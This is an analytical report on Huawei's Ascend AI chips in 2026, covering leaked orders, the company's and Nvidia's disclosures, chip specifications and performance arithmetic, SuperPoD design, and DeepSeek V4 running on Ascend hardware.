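The four companies cannot have been Huawei's main customers for long, because the large private firms bought few Ascend chips in 2025, when Huawei's AI chip revenue was reportedly $7.5 billion. Much of that revenue must have come from other customers, presumably including public bodies and state-owned telecom operators. China's government has since strengthened that market by ordering all new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Reuters reported the order in November 2025, and *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes it. The order guarantees demand for Chinese chips, but it sets no quantity and does not require anyone to choose Huawei.

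### How much weight the leaks can bear

The reports differ in how many people stand behind them and in how close they come to a finished sale.

| Date | Buyer | Outlet | People cited | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | ByteDance | TechNode, from Icsmart | not stated | over 40 billion yuan | plan and first order |
| 27 March 2026 | ByteDance, Alibaba | Reuters | 2 | none given | plan to order |
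| 3 April 2026 | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | The Information | 5 | hundreds of thousands of 950PRs in all | orders |
| Early September 2026 | DeepSeek | Сизов, from Bloomberg | not stated | at least 160,000 950DTs | plan |
| 10 September 2026 | ByteDance | Reuters | 3 | none given for Huawei | existing supplier |
| 2 December 2026 | Tencent | AsiaOne, from Reuters | 1 | none given | existing supplier |

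No report gives the number of chips Huawei has delivered to any of the four companies, though two imply deliveries by describing Huawei as an existing supplier. The leaks are good evidence that China's largest internet companies turned to Ascend in 2026, because different outlets reported it over several months and Tencent's public remarks support it. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips each company bought.

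The sources may also have had reasons to talk. Reports that a chip is popular and scarce help Huawei by encouraging other customers to order early and accept higher prices. A buyer can use them to show Beijing that it is supporting domestic suppliers. DeepSeek was trying to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure, and investors would want to know that it could get chips. Even Nvidia can benefit, because it argues in Washington that export controls give the Chinese market to its competitors. The sources are unnamed, so these motives are guesses, and a self-interested source may still be telling the truth. The reports that DeepSeek may wait more than a year for its chips and does not plan to train on them deserve more trust, because Huawei would probably not want customers to read them.

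Even an accurate report of an order can overstate demand when chips are scarce. Suppose three companies each need 100,000 cards but expect Huawei to fill only half of any order. Each orders 200,000, so Huawei's order book shows 600,000 cards when the companies need only 300,000. Demand is also overstated if a company places the same order with Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar, because all three suppliers count it.

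None of the reports says that Huawei's customers are doing this, but the conditions for it exist, since prices are rising and suppliers are moving scarce chips from one customer to another. Prepayments and long-term contracts discourage it because a company that has paid in advance cannot easily cancel its order. Tencent has made such commitments for computing power but has not said whether they cover Ascend chips.

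Inflated orders would probably do little harm to Huawei's 2026 revenue. If customers had ordered 1.5 million 950PRs but needed only a million, demand would still exceed the 750,000 that Huawei planned to ship. The risk is greater in 2027, when Huawei expects to make more chips and Alibaba and ByteDance plan to use more of their own.

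## Public statements and accounts of Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei has not publicly confirmed the $12 billion forecast, but it has published its accounts and answered journalists' questions about Ascend supply. Nvidia has told investors how little it still sells in China. Both companies spoke on the record, unlike the anonymous sources of the leaked orders.

### Huawei's accounts

Huawei belongs to its employees and has no listed shares, but it publishes annual and half-year reports, partly for bond investors. Its recent annual reports divide revenue among ICT infrastructure, consumer devices, cloud computing, digital power and car technology, and do not list Ascend separately. Ascend cards and servers fall under ICT infrastructure, together with mobile-network equipment, while rented computing time counts as cloud revenue.

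Huawei's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 467.8 billion yuan ($69.6 billion), up 9.55% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). That is an increase of about 41 billion yuan. The forecast implies that Ascend revenue will grow by $4.5 billion, or roughly 30 billion yuan, over the full year. If Huawei booked half of that growth by June, Ascend accounted for 15 billion yuan of the increase. The reported revenue is consistent with this, but slightly better sales of phones or cars would produce the same total.

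Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reported that Huawei's first-half net profit fell 36% to 23.8 billion yuan. Research spending rose by about 24 billion yuan, more than the 13 billion yuan fall in profit. Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%*, which draws on Reuters, also lists higher input costs and a changing product mix among the causes. Expensive memory makes Ascend cards costlier to build, but Huawei also buys memory for its phones, so it is hard to infer what it earns on Ascend from its total profit.

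Huawei's third-quarter statements are normally brief and cover the company as a whole. Unless Huawei changes how it reports, even the 2026 annual report, due in spring 2027, will not show whether Ascend revenue reached $12 billion.

### What Huawei said about supply in September 2026

The most detailed public evidence on deliveries comes from a session with journalists on 17 September 2026, during Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman who had presented the Ascend roadmap a year earlier, and Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, answered questions. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) reproduces the English summary that Huawei issued on 30 September. Longer Chinese versions appear in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

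Xu said that the supply of the 950PR, which accounts for most of the orders in the forecast, was "not very big". Customers were still testing SuperPoDs built on the 950DT, and Huawei would begin supplying them on a large scale in late 2026 or early 2027. Asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese AI companies to train on Ascend, he replied that supply mattered more than persuasion, since Huawei could sell only as many chips as its manufacturers produced.

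Xu gave more detail about the older 910C. Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 384 of these processors each, or at least 384,000 processors, according to 凤凰网. That is about 60% of ChinaTalk's count of 650,000, so the claim is compatible with outside estimates of production. The roughly 270,000 processors in the systems added since September 2025 would be worth $3.6 billion at the early 2026 board price. Some of that revenue belongs to late 2025, and Xu did not say how much.

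Xu expected supply and demand for AI chips to balance worldwide around 2029, and later in China. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's phone business, acknowledged on 29 September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand and that both phones and Ascend chips needed their capacity. According to a later article on 虎嗅网, he also said Huawei had enough chips for its planned phone shipments. Huawei has evidently not given all the advanced capacity it can get to Ascend.

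Liao expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and each laboratory would need a cluster of about 200,000 processors. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million processors, close to Epoch AI's estimate of Ascend production for all of 2026. But Liao works for the supplier, and he did not say that any of these laboratories had ordered such a cluster or would choose Ascend for it.

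The English summary describes a SuperCluster of 256,000 Ascend cards that Huawei was already installing and testing, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the summary. If all the cards were 950DTs at September's price, they would cost 64 billion yuan, or $9.5 billion. Huawei did not disclose the customer, the chip version or the number of cards in place. The cluster was probably far from complete, since Xu said that supply of one version was small and that systems built on the other were still being tested.

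### What the delivery dates mean for 2026 revenue

Huawei books revenue only when customers take control of the goods, so the 950DT has a few weeks at most to add to the 2026 total. If Huawei can deliver 40,000 cards a month once large-scale supply begins, at 250,000 yuan each, customers would receive $1.5 billion of cards in 2026 with a 1 December start. A 1 January start would move that revenue to 2027. Even the December start may be too late for complete SuperPoDs to count towards 2026, because customers may test them before taking control.

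The 950PR matters more to the forecast. To ship 750,000 cards evenly between July and December, Huawei would have had to deliver about 320,000 by the day Xu spoke. He may have had a number that large in mind and called it small compared with demand. But that would be a remarkable output for eleven weeks, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs in more than a year. More likely, deliveries were behind that pace. If Huawei had shipped 150,000 cards by mid-September, it would need to ship 40,000 a week for the rest of the year to reach its target, rather than 29,000.

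Huawei could still meet the forecast if it delivered fewer 950PRs than planned, because September's card prices were much higher than those of the spring and it could also sell 910Cs. Delaying 200,000 of the planned 950PRs until January 2027 would reduce 2026 revenue by $1.8 billion at 60,000 yuan each, or $2.4 billion at 80,000. Huawei would then depend more on the older 910C than the Financial Times' sources suggested when they said most orders were for the 950PR.

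Huawei has so far only just kept to its roadmap for the 950 series. The 950PR went into mass production in the last month of its promised quarter, and the 950DT seems to be following the same pattern. Huawei can launch a chip in the promised quarter and still deliver most of the units in the next one.

### The cloud service and the export cluster

Huawei also offers the new processors for rent. At the conference, Zhou Yuefeng, the head of its cloud business, announced a cloud service using clusters of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards, due to open in China on 30 September and worldwide on 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) also reports Huawei's statement that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. This appears to conflict with Xu's remark that the 950DT systems were under test. The two statements may both be true if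 a few small systems were already serving customers while the large ones were not ready.

Renting out Ascend cards through its cloud will add little to Huawei's 2026 revenue. If Huawei charged the 250,000-yuan price of a 950DT as rent spread evenly over five years, each card would bring in 50,000 yuan a year, or 12,500 yuan in the last quarter of 2026. A cluster of 1,024 cards would add about $1.9 million to that quarter's revenue, compared with $38 million if Huawei sold the cards outright. Every processor that Huawei keeps for its cloud makes the 2026 target harder to reach, whether or not the forecast includes rent.

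Xu said Huawei had no plans for a general sales push outside China because it could not meet demand at home. It was testing systems in several countries and supplying small quantities to customers who could not buy elsewhere or wanted a second supplier. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's account of a Beijing-backed campaign, led by Huawei, to spread Chinese technology abroad. Because Huawei has so few chips to spare, the campaign can hardly add much to Ascend revenue in 2026.

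The billion-yuan cluster that opened in mid-November serves foreign customers without exporting any chips. It is in Shantou, on China's southern coast, beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Its Ascend 950DTs process data that foreign users send by cable, and the results go back abroad, an arrangement known in China as token export. A Chinese company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, operates the cluster, so any hardware it bought from Huawei was a domestic sale. ServerNews calls this the first 950DT cluster but also mentions one that Huawei and China Telecom opened in Shanghai in September, with room for up to 1,024 processors. The Shantou cluster is more likely the first built for foreign customers. Both projects are very small compared with Huawei's $12 billion forecast.

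### Nvidia's filings

US law requires Nvidia, whose shares trade in New York, to report risks and results to investors. In its annual filing for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia stated that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing. From February 2026 the US government let Nvidia ship small quantities of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers. Nvidia reported in August that it had not sold everything the licences covered, and that H200 sales under them made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to 虎嗅网. Data-centre revenue was $89 billion, so these sales were less than $890 million.

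A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's warning that its revenue forecast for the July 2025 quarter would have been $8 billion higher without the US export restrictions. That is two-thirds of what Huawei expected from Ascend in all of 2026. Even if the $8 billion estimate was generous, Nvidia lost much more business in China than Huawei forecast for Ascend. This leaves ample demand for $12 billion of Ascend sales, as long as Chinese companies accept the substitute and Huawei can make enough chips.

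Nvidia told investors in August that it expected revenue of $108 billion in the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales in China. This was a cautious assumption and does not mean that Nvidia expected to sell nothing there. Any H200s sold in China would add to the forecast figure. Nvidia also said it would struggle to offer a competitive chip that both the US and Chinese governments would approve, and that its absence from China was helping rivals win customers and developers.

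Nvidia's filings cover only its sales, which are less than what Chinese companies use. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre, for example, the buyer is the data centre's owner. Smuggled chips are not counted as Chinese sales either. Chinese companies can also keep using older Nvidia chips they already own, whose original sale brings Nvidia no further revenue in 2026.

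### Whether Ascend has overtaken Nvidia

Xu also claimed that Ascend had passed Nvidia in China. In Huawei's English summary, he says that Nvidia's market share is hard to establish, but that "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA." The Chinese wording in 虎嗅网 is softer because it includes 应该, which makes the claim closer to "Ascend has probably passed Nvidia." He gave no percentage, period or unit. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), following The Register, reported the remark as a statement about sales, although Xu had been asked about market share.

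The claim is easy to believe if Xu meant current sales. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, and even a third of that between May and July would exceed $890 million, the upper limit for Nvidia's licensed H200 business. The claim is much less certain if Xu meant all the processors that Chinese companies have installed, because they had bought about 1.5 million H20s alone by April 2025, as well as other Nvidia models in earlier years.

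Nvidia's statements deserve more weight than Xu's because Nvidia faces greater penalties for false ones. Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. Outside auditors examine the annual accounts but not the quarterly figures, so the H200 number has not passed a full audit. Their opinion on the annual accounts does not cover Nvidia's description of its risks, so "effectively foreclosed" is management's judgement. Companies also tend to describe risks in strong terms, since shareholders rarely sue over a danger that the company overstated. Huawei faces little penalty if its count of the market is wrong, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without knowing what went into it.

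Each company also benefits from its own account. Nvidia's account supports its lobbying in Washington against export controls. Huawei wants customers to see Ascend as the new standard in China so that their engineers will commit to its software, and it puts pressure on Chinese chip factories to expand by talking about scarcity.

Some of Xu's statements were less favorable to Huawei, which makes them more credible. He said in September that the 950PR was scarce and that 950DT systems might not arrive until January, which gives customers good reason to consider buying from Cambricon instead. Xu also conceded that Ascend still trailed some competitors, and according to 凤凰网 he said that customers chose Huawei for geopolitical reasons and to avoid relying on a single supplier. In his view, Chinese chips are attractive because no foreign government can cut off the supply, even if the chips are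 less advanced.

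## Specifications and measured performance of the Ascend chips

How far Ascend chips trail Nvidia's depends on the task. The Ascend 950's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is half that of Nvidia's H200 but more than three times that of the H20, which Chinese companies were buying in large numbers until April 2025. One version of the 950 matches the H20's memory bandwidth, and the other has less than half of it.

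The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) for 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. Unmarked values are the makers' claims, and real programs run slower. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950PR's memory figures.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78† | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s† | – | 2025 |
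| Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – | late 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | none | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 400 W | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,100 W | 2025 |

† marks derived values. The 910C's speed is Huawei's total for a 384-chip system divided by 384, and its bandwidth is double the 950PR's, following Epoch AI. A dash marks a figure that Huawei's roadmap leaves out, and "none" means the chip's hardware doesn't support the format.

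The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either 950 in FP4 and has twice the 950DT's bandwidth. Its successor, Rubin, is due in the second half of 2026 and has 22 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR is closer to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card with the same FP4 speed and bandwidth.

### FP8, FP4 and the claim of 2.8 times an H20

FP8 and FP4 store a number in eight or four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Using fewer bits saves memory and transfer time. It also allows simpler multipliers, so more of them fit on the same area of silicon. Peak speed therefore roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves.

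FP4 is less precise than FP8 or FP16. Its common form has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so a weight of 2.4 is rounded to 2. MXFP4, which the 950 supports, reduces the rounding error by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB in FP16, 32 GB in FP8 and 17 GB in MXFP4. The 950 also supports Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, which Xu said comes close to the precision of FP16.

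Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the 950PR outperforms the H20 by 2.8 times, but added that nobody can verify it because Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H20, has no native FP4. An H20 can store weights in four bits but must convert them to a larger format before multiplying them, so its arithmetic never runs faster than its FP8 peak of 0.296 PFLOPS.

At published peak speeds, the 950PR is 3.4 times as fast as the H20 if both use FP8, and 6.8 times as fast if the 950PR uses FP4 and the H20 uses FP8. Neither ratio matches the 2.8 figure, which may come from a particular program or from a card that runs below the chip's full speed. A ServerNews headline gave a similar figure, "almost three times", for the Atlas 350, Huawei's inference card. Without knowing the program and the number format, a buyer cannot tell which jobs would run 2.8 times as fast.

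Tom's Hardware also placed the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, but this again holds only when comparing different number formats. The 950PR reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, about the same as the 1.98 PFLOPS that both Nvidia chips reach in FP8. In FP8, the 950PR is half as fast as either.

### Prefill on the 950PR, decode on the 950DT

The 950PR's slower memory greatly affects its speed in decode, when the chip generates the answer, but has little effect in prefill, when it processes the prompt.

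Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens to a model with 32 billion weights in FP8 and gets an answer of 500 tokens. Each token requires about two operations per weight, so prefill takes

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 512 trillion operations

At peak speed, a 950 needs 0.51 seconds for this. It reads the 32 GB of weights only once, because it applies each weight to all 8,000 tokens, and that read takes only 20 milliseconds even with the 950PR's slower memory. During decode, however, the chip reads all 32 GB again for every token. Each read takes 20 milliseconds on the 950PR and 8 on the 950DT, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

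| Chip | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 s | 10.0 s | 10.5 s |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 s | 4.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.7 s | 4.0 s | 5.7 s |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.3 s | 3.3 s | 3.6 s |

In these best cases for a single user, the 950PR reads prompts faster than the H20 but writes output much more slowly. When serving more than about 90 users at once, the 950PR would write more tokens per second in total than the H20, whose total stops rising at about 37 users because it reaches the limit of its computing power.

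But that calculation leaves out each conversation's key-value cache. If each of 60 users has a 1 GB cache, the chip must read 92 GB for every round of tokens. The 950PR takes 58 milliseconds to do this and the H20 takes 23, so the H20 is again 2.5 times as fast.

An operator can avoid the problem by using both kinds of chip. The 950PR processes the prompt and sends the resulting cache to a 950DT, which generates the answer. The 950's link carries about 1 TB/s in each direction, so a 1 GB cache transfers in about a millisecond. Until the 950DT ships in volume, buyers of the 950PR have to generate answers on other hardware or accept slow output. The 910C has twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, which may be one reason customers still wanted the older chip in 2026.

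Xu said the 950PR's other main use is recommendation systems, which choose the video or product a user sees next. These systems look up many small, scattered pieces of data. Earlier Ascend chips fetched at least 512 bytes at a time, so a program that needed only 128 bytes wasted three-quarters of the bandwidth. The 950 can fetch 128 bytes at a time, which avoids that waste. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on recommendation systems, so they have a use for the 950PR beyond chatbots.

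### What memory the 950PR uses

Accounts differ on which type of memory the 950PR uses. The sources who told Reuters the chip's price in March 2026 said the standard card used DDR memory, the type found in most computers. Xu had said the 950PR would use HiBL 1.0, which Huawei developed itself and described as a "low-cost HBM".

Epoch AI thinks the memory is not conventional HBM and probably resembles LPDDR, the low-power form of DDR used in phones. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows what look like memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also thinks a Chinese memory maker may have designed a hybrid specially for Huawei.

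At 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, "ordinary DDR" cannot mean standard memory modules. A typical DDR5 server module delivers about 51 GB/s, so a card would need about 31 of them. LPDDR soldered beside the processor could reach 1.6 TB/s. At 8.5 gigabits per second on each data line, a common speed for the current generation, it would need about 1,500 lines. For comparison, a single HBM stack has 1,024.

Reuters and Huawei were therefore probably describing the same parts, since HiBL is a brand name, not a memory standard, and LPDDR belongs to the DDR family. Reuters' sources seem to have described the memory more accurately than Huawei, which called it "HBM", but the evidence is one unconfirmed photograph and some arithmetic. Huawei's roadmap lists only one memory for the 950PR, so it is unclear what the premium version with faster memory is.

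### How SuperPoDs make up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for having slower chips than Nvidia's by linking more of them. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Huawei's cloud business rents out as CloudMatrix384, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and reaches 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, reaches about 180 PFLOPS. Huawei's system is therefore about 1.7 times as fast, with more than five times as many chips.

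The SuperPoD also draws nearly four times as much power as comparable GB200 systems, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly 2.3 times as much per operation. If the Nvidia rack draws 140 kilowatts, the SuperPoD draws about 550, or 4.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 2.4 million yuan a year, about 7% of the price of the 384 boards in early 2026. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia chips would probably not reject Ascend because of that expense. The extra power is a bigger problem for a data centre with a limited grid connection.

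The Atlas 950 SuperPoD takes the same approach much further, with 8,192 processors in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin rack. That rack holds 72 processors, so by Huawei's figures one Rubin processor has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs.

Linking so many chips can also slow communication between distant ones. In the 384-chip system, every processor can send 0.4 TB/s to any other, even while all the rest do the same. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot maintain this among 8,192 chips, so the company connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Each 950DT can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the speed between distant chips.

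Nvidia's current racks have guaranteed bandwidth of 0.9 TB/s among their 72 processors, but only 0.1 TB/s to chips in other racks. A SuperPoD may therefore do better on programs that need hundreds of chips to work closely together. Mixture-of-experts models are the most likely to benefit. They consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip stores and reads fewer weights. The chips exchange mostly tiny messages, so bandwidth matters less than how quickly each chip can send and receive a message.

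Huawei says large SuperPoDs also make training more efficient. *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地* (Wang, 2026), a keynote by another of its rotating chairmen, cites a Huawei simulation of clusters with 100,000 processors. In the simulation, clusters built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of their peak speed as clusters built from eight-chip servers. Wang said that communication took more than 40% of training time on the conventional servers. If it took exactly 40%, removing all of it would make training 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take about 64% of the time, or the SuperPoDs would have to save time in other ways, so the result needs to be tested on real clusters.

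### Measured results

The most detailed measurements of Ascend hardware date from 2025 and concern the 910C. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, describes running DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, on the 384-chip system. The team ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and spread the experts over as many as 320 dies. Because the 910C lacks FP8 support, they converted the model to 8-bit integers and reported that it stayed about as accurate.

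Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. During decode, it generated 1,943 tokens per second across all users, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. Lowering the limit on that wait to 15 milliseconds reduced output to 538 tokens per second, because the chip could serve fewer users at once.

For comparison, DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its Nvidia H800s generated about 1,850 tokens per second, averaged over a day of real traffic. The H800 has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, close to the 910C's 3.2 TB/s, so similar decode speeds would be expected. But Huawei's engineers chose the conditions of their test and tuned the software for it, so ordinary customers should expect lower speeds than the paper reports.

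Xu projected in 2025 that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would generate 19.6 million tokens per second in inference, 26.5 times as many as the 384-chip system. These figures imply about 1,930 tokens per second for each 910C, almost exactly the decode speed in the CloudMatrix384 paper, and 2,390 for each 950DT. The newer chip would be only 24% faster, although it adds FP8 and FP4. Its memory bandwidth is 25% higher, so Huawei seems to expect memory bandwidth to remain the limit on inference speed.

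The training projection is weaker. Xu promised 17 times the performance of the older system from 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. The larger system may lose time to communication between chips. Huawei may also have based the projection on 16-bit arithmetic, and it has not given a 16-bit speed for the 950. Either explanation would fit DeepSeek's reported plan to use its 950DTs only for inference.

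### The roadmap announced in September 2026

Wang announced that Huawei will have the Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter of that year. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT has 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT, and reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4. The 960PR has 192 GB at 2.4 TB/s and reaches 8 PFLOPS in FP4, double what observers had expected, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). The 970 should follow in 2028 with 14.4 TB/s and 14 PFLOPS in FP4, and the 980 in 2029.

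A SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960s would match the FP8 speed of the Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Huawei plans to move the optical parts closer to the processors, which Wang said would save more than 550 kilowatts per machine, or about 134 watts per chip. Wang said 5,500 of the new parts would replace 48,000 conventional optical modules, while TechNode reported 40,000. At the stated capacity of 7.2 terabits per second each, the new parts could replace 49,500 modules that each carry 0.8 terabits per second, so Wang's number is closer.

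The earlier date for the 960DT could hurt sales of the 950DT in 2027. A customer whose 950DTs would arrive in the middle of that year has reason to ask for the faster chip instead.

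## A case study: DeepSeek V4 on Ascend hardware

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, one week before the Financial Times reported Huawei's $12 billion forecast. Huawei announced within hours that its Ascend systems could run the model, and five days later Reuters credited V4 with a surge in demand for the 950 chips. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a long technical report, so outsiders can check much of this account.

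### The model's size and design

DeepSeek (2026) describes two versions in its English release note. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights) and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek's model card (2026) gives 285 billion for Flash, presumably because of rounding. Press figures from before the release are less reliable. On 7 April TrendForce relayed an estimate of up to 1 trillion parameters, with about 37 billion used per token. The second figure may have been a guess based on the older V3.2, which uses 37 billion. The final version of V4-Pro followed on 13 August, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

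Both versions are mixture-of-experts models, so most of the network is idle for any given token. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of Pro's 61 layers has 384 experts. The model picks six of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Flash has 43 layers with 256 experts each and also picks six.

DeepSeek stores the weights of these selectable experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8. The experts hold about 1.55 trillion of Pro's parameters, so the whole model takes roughly 870 GB, compared with 3,200 GB in 16-bit numbers. It would almost fill the memory of seven Ascend 950PRs. The chips read only about 38 GB of weights to produce one token for one user, but much more when they serve many users at once, because different tokens go to different experts.

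FP4 reduces V4's memory use more than its computing time. The model multiplies 4-bit expert weights by 8-bit inputs, and DeepSeek notes that current hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. The 950's advertised 2 PFLOPS in FP4 therefore doesn't apply to most of V4's arithmetic. Reuters wrote that the 950PR was the only Chinese chip to support a more compressed number format, but that support probably makes V4, as DeepSeek released it, only slightly faster.

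For a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro's key-value cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. The smaller cache saves more time per token on the 950PR, whose memory is slow, than on a chip with faster memory.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about Ascend

The technical report mentions Ascend in describing one piece of software. When a model's experts are on different chips, each token's data must travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups called waves, and the chips compute one wave while the data for the next is on its way. The company "validated" this scheme on Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its AI chips). Inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good conventional software, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks that need quick responses.

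DeepSeek didn't give separate results for Ascend. The figures compare new software with old, so a buyer can't use them to compare Ascend chips with Nvidia chips. At launch DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of this code, although it released other software for Ascend in September.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links between chips need to be. For V4-Pro, 1 GB/s is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950 at its FP8 peak would therefore need about 163 GB/s, a sixth of what its link carries. V4's experts don't need all the bandwidth that Huawei promotes so heavily, at least between nearby chips.

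### Which chips trained V4

Press accounts of V4's training conflict. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had trained the model on Ascend chips and so avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. But Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

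Reports from outside the company suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said the same about the finished model but wouldn't reveal how the government knew. Asianet Newsable, summarising Reuters, added that DeepSeek planned to credit Huawei's chips publicly. Neither the release note nor the model card credits them or names any training hardware.

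The technical report gives batch sizes and learning rates for the training runs but doesn't identify the chips. Some details suggest Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek calls its machines a "GPU cluster", whereas it calls Ascend chips NPUs. Its code for the backward pass, which runs only in training, keeps a separate buffer for each streaming multiprocessor (SM), Nvidia's name for the computing units in its chips. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the training on Nvidia hardware, though these details don't show whether it used Blackwell chips. Huawei's claim about Flash may also be true. Late in training, a model learns from answers it generates itself. Generating them is a form of inference, which could have been done on Ascend chips.

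### Same-day support from Huawei and Nvidia

In February, The Standard reported, citing sources, that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks of early access to V4, but not the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. TrendForce, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek had delayed V4 for months while it rewrote parts of the model with Huawei and Cambricon.

On release day, Pan, Baptista and Master (2026) reported in *Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4* that Huawei had promised full support for V4 on its Ascend 950 supernodes. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) describes a livestream in which Huawei engineers explained how they had adapted the 950PR, the 950DT and CANN. CGTN (2026) reported that Huawei's older A2 and A3 products could also run both versions of V4. The A3's 910C chips must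 first convert V4's numbers to a format they support.

The best outside check is SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which concluded that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supported V4 properly on the first day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA supported them properly. The article also reports that Huawei hardware has served part of DeepSeek's API, the paid service for developers, since V4's release day. This is good evidence that Ascend can run V4 for real customers, but the share of requests it handles is unknown.

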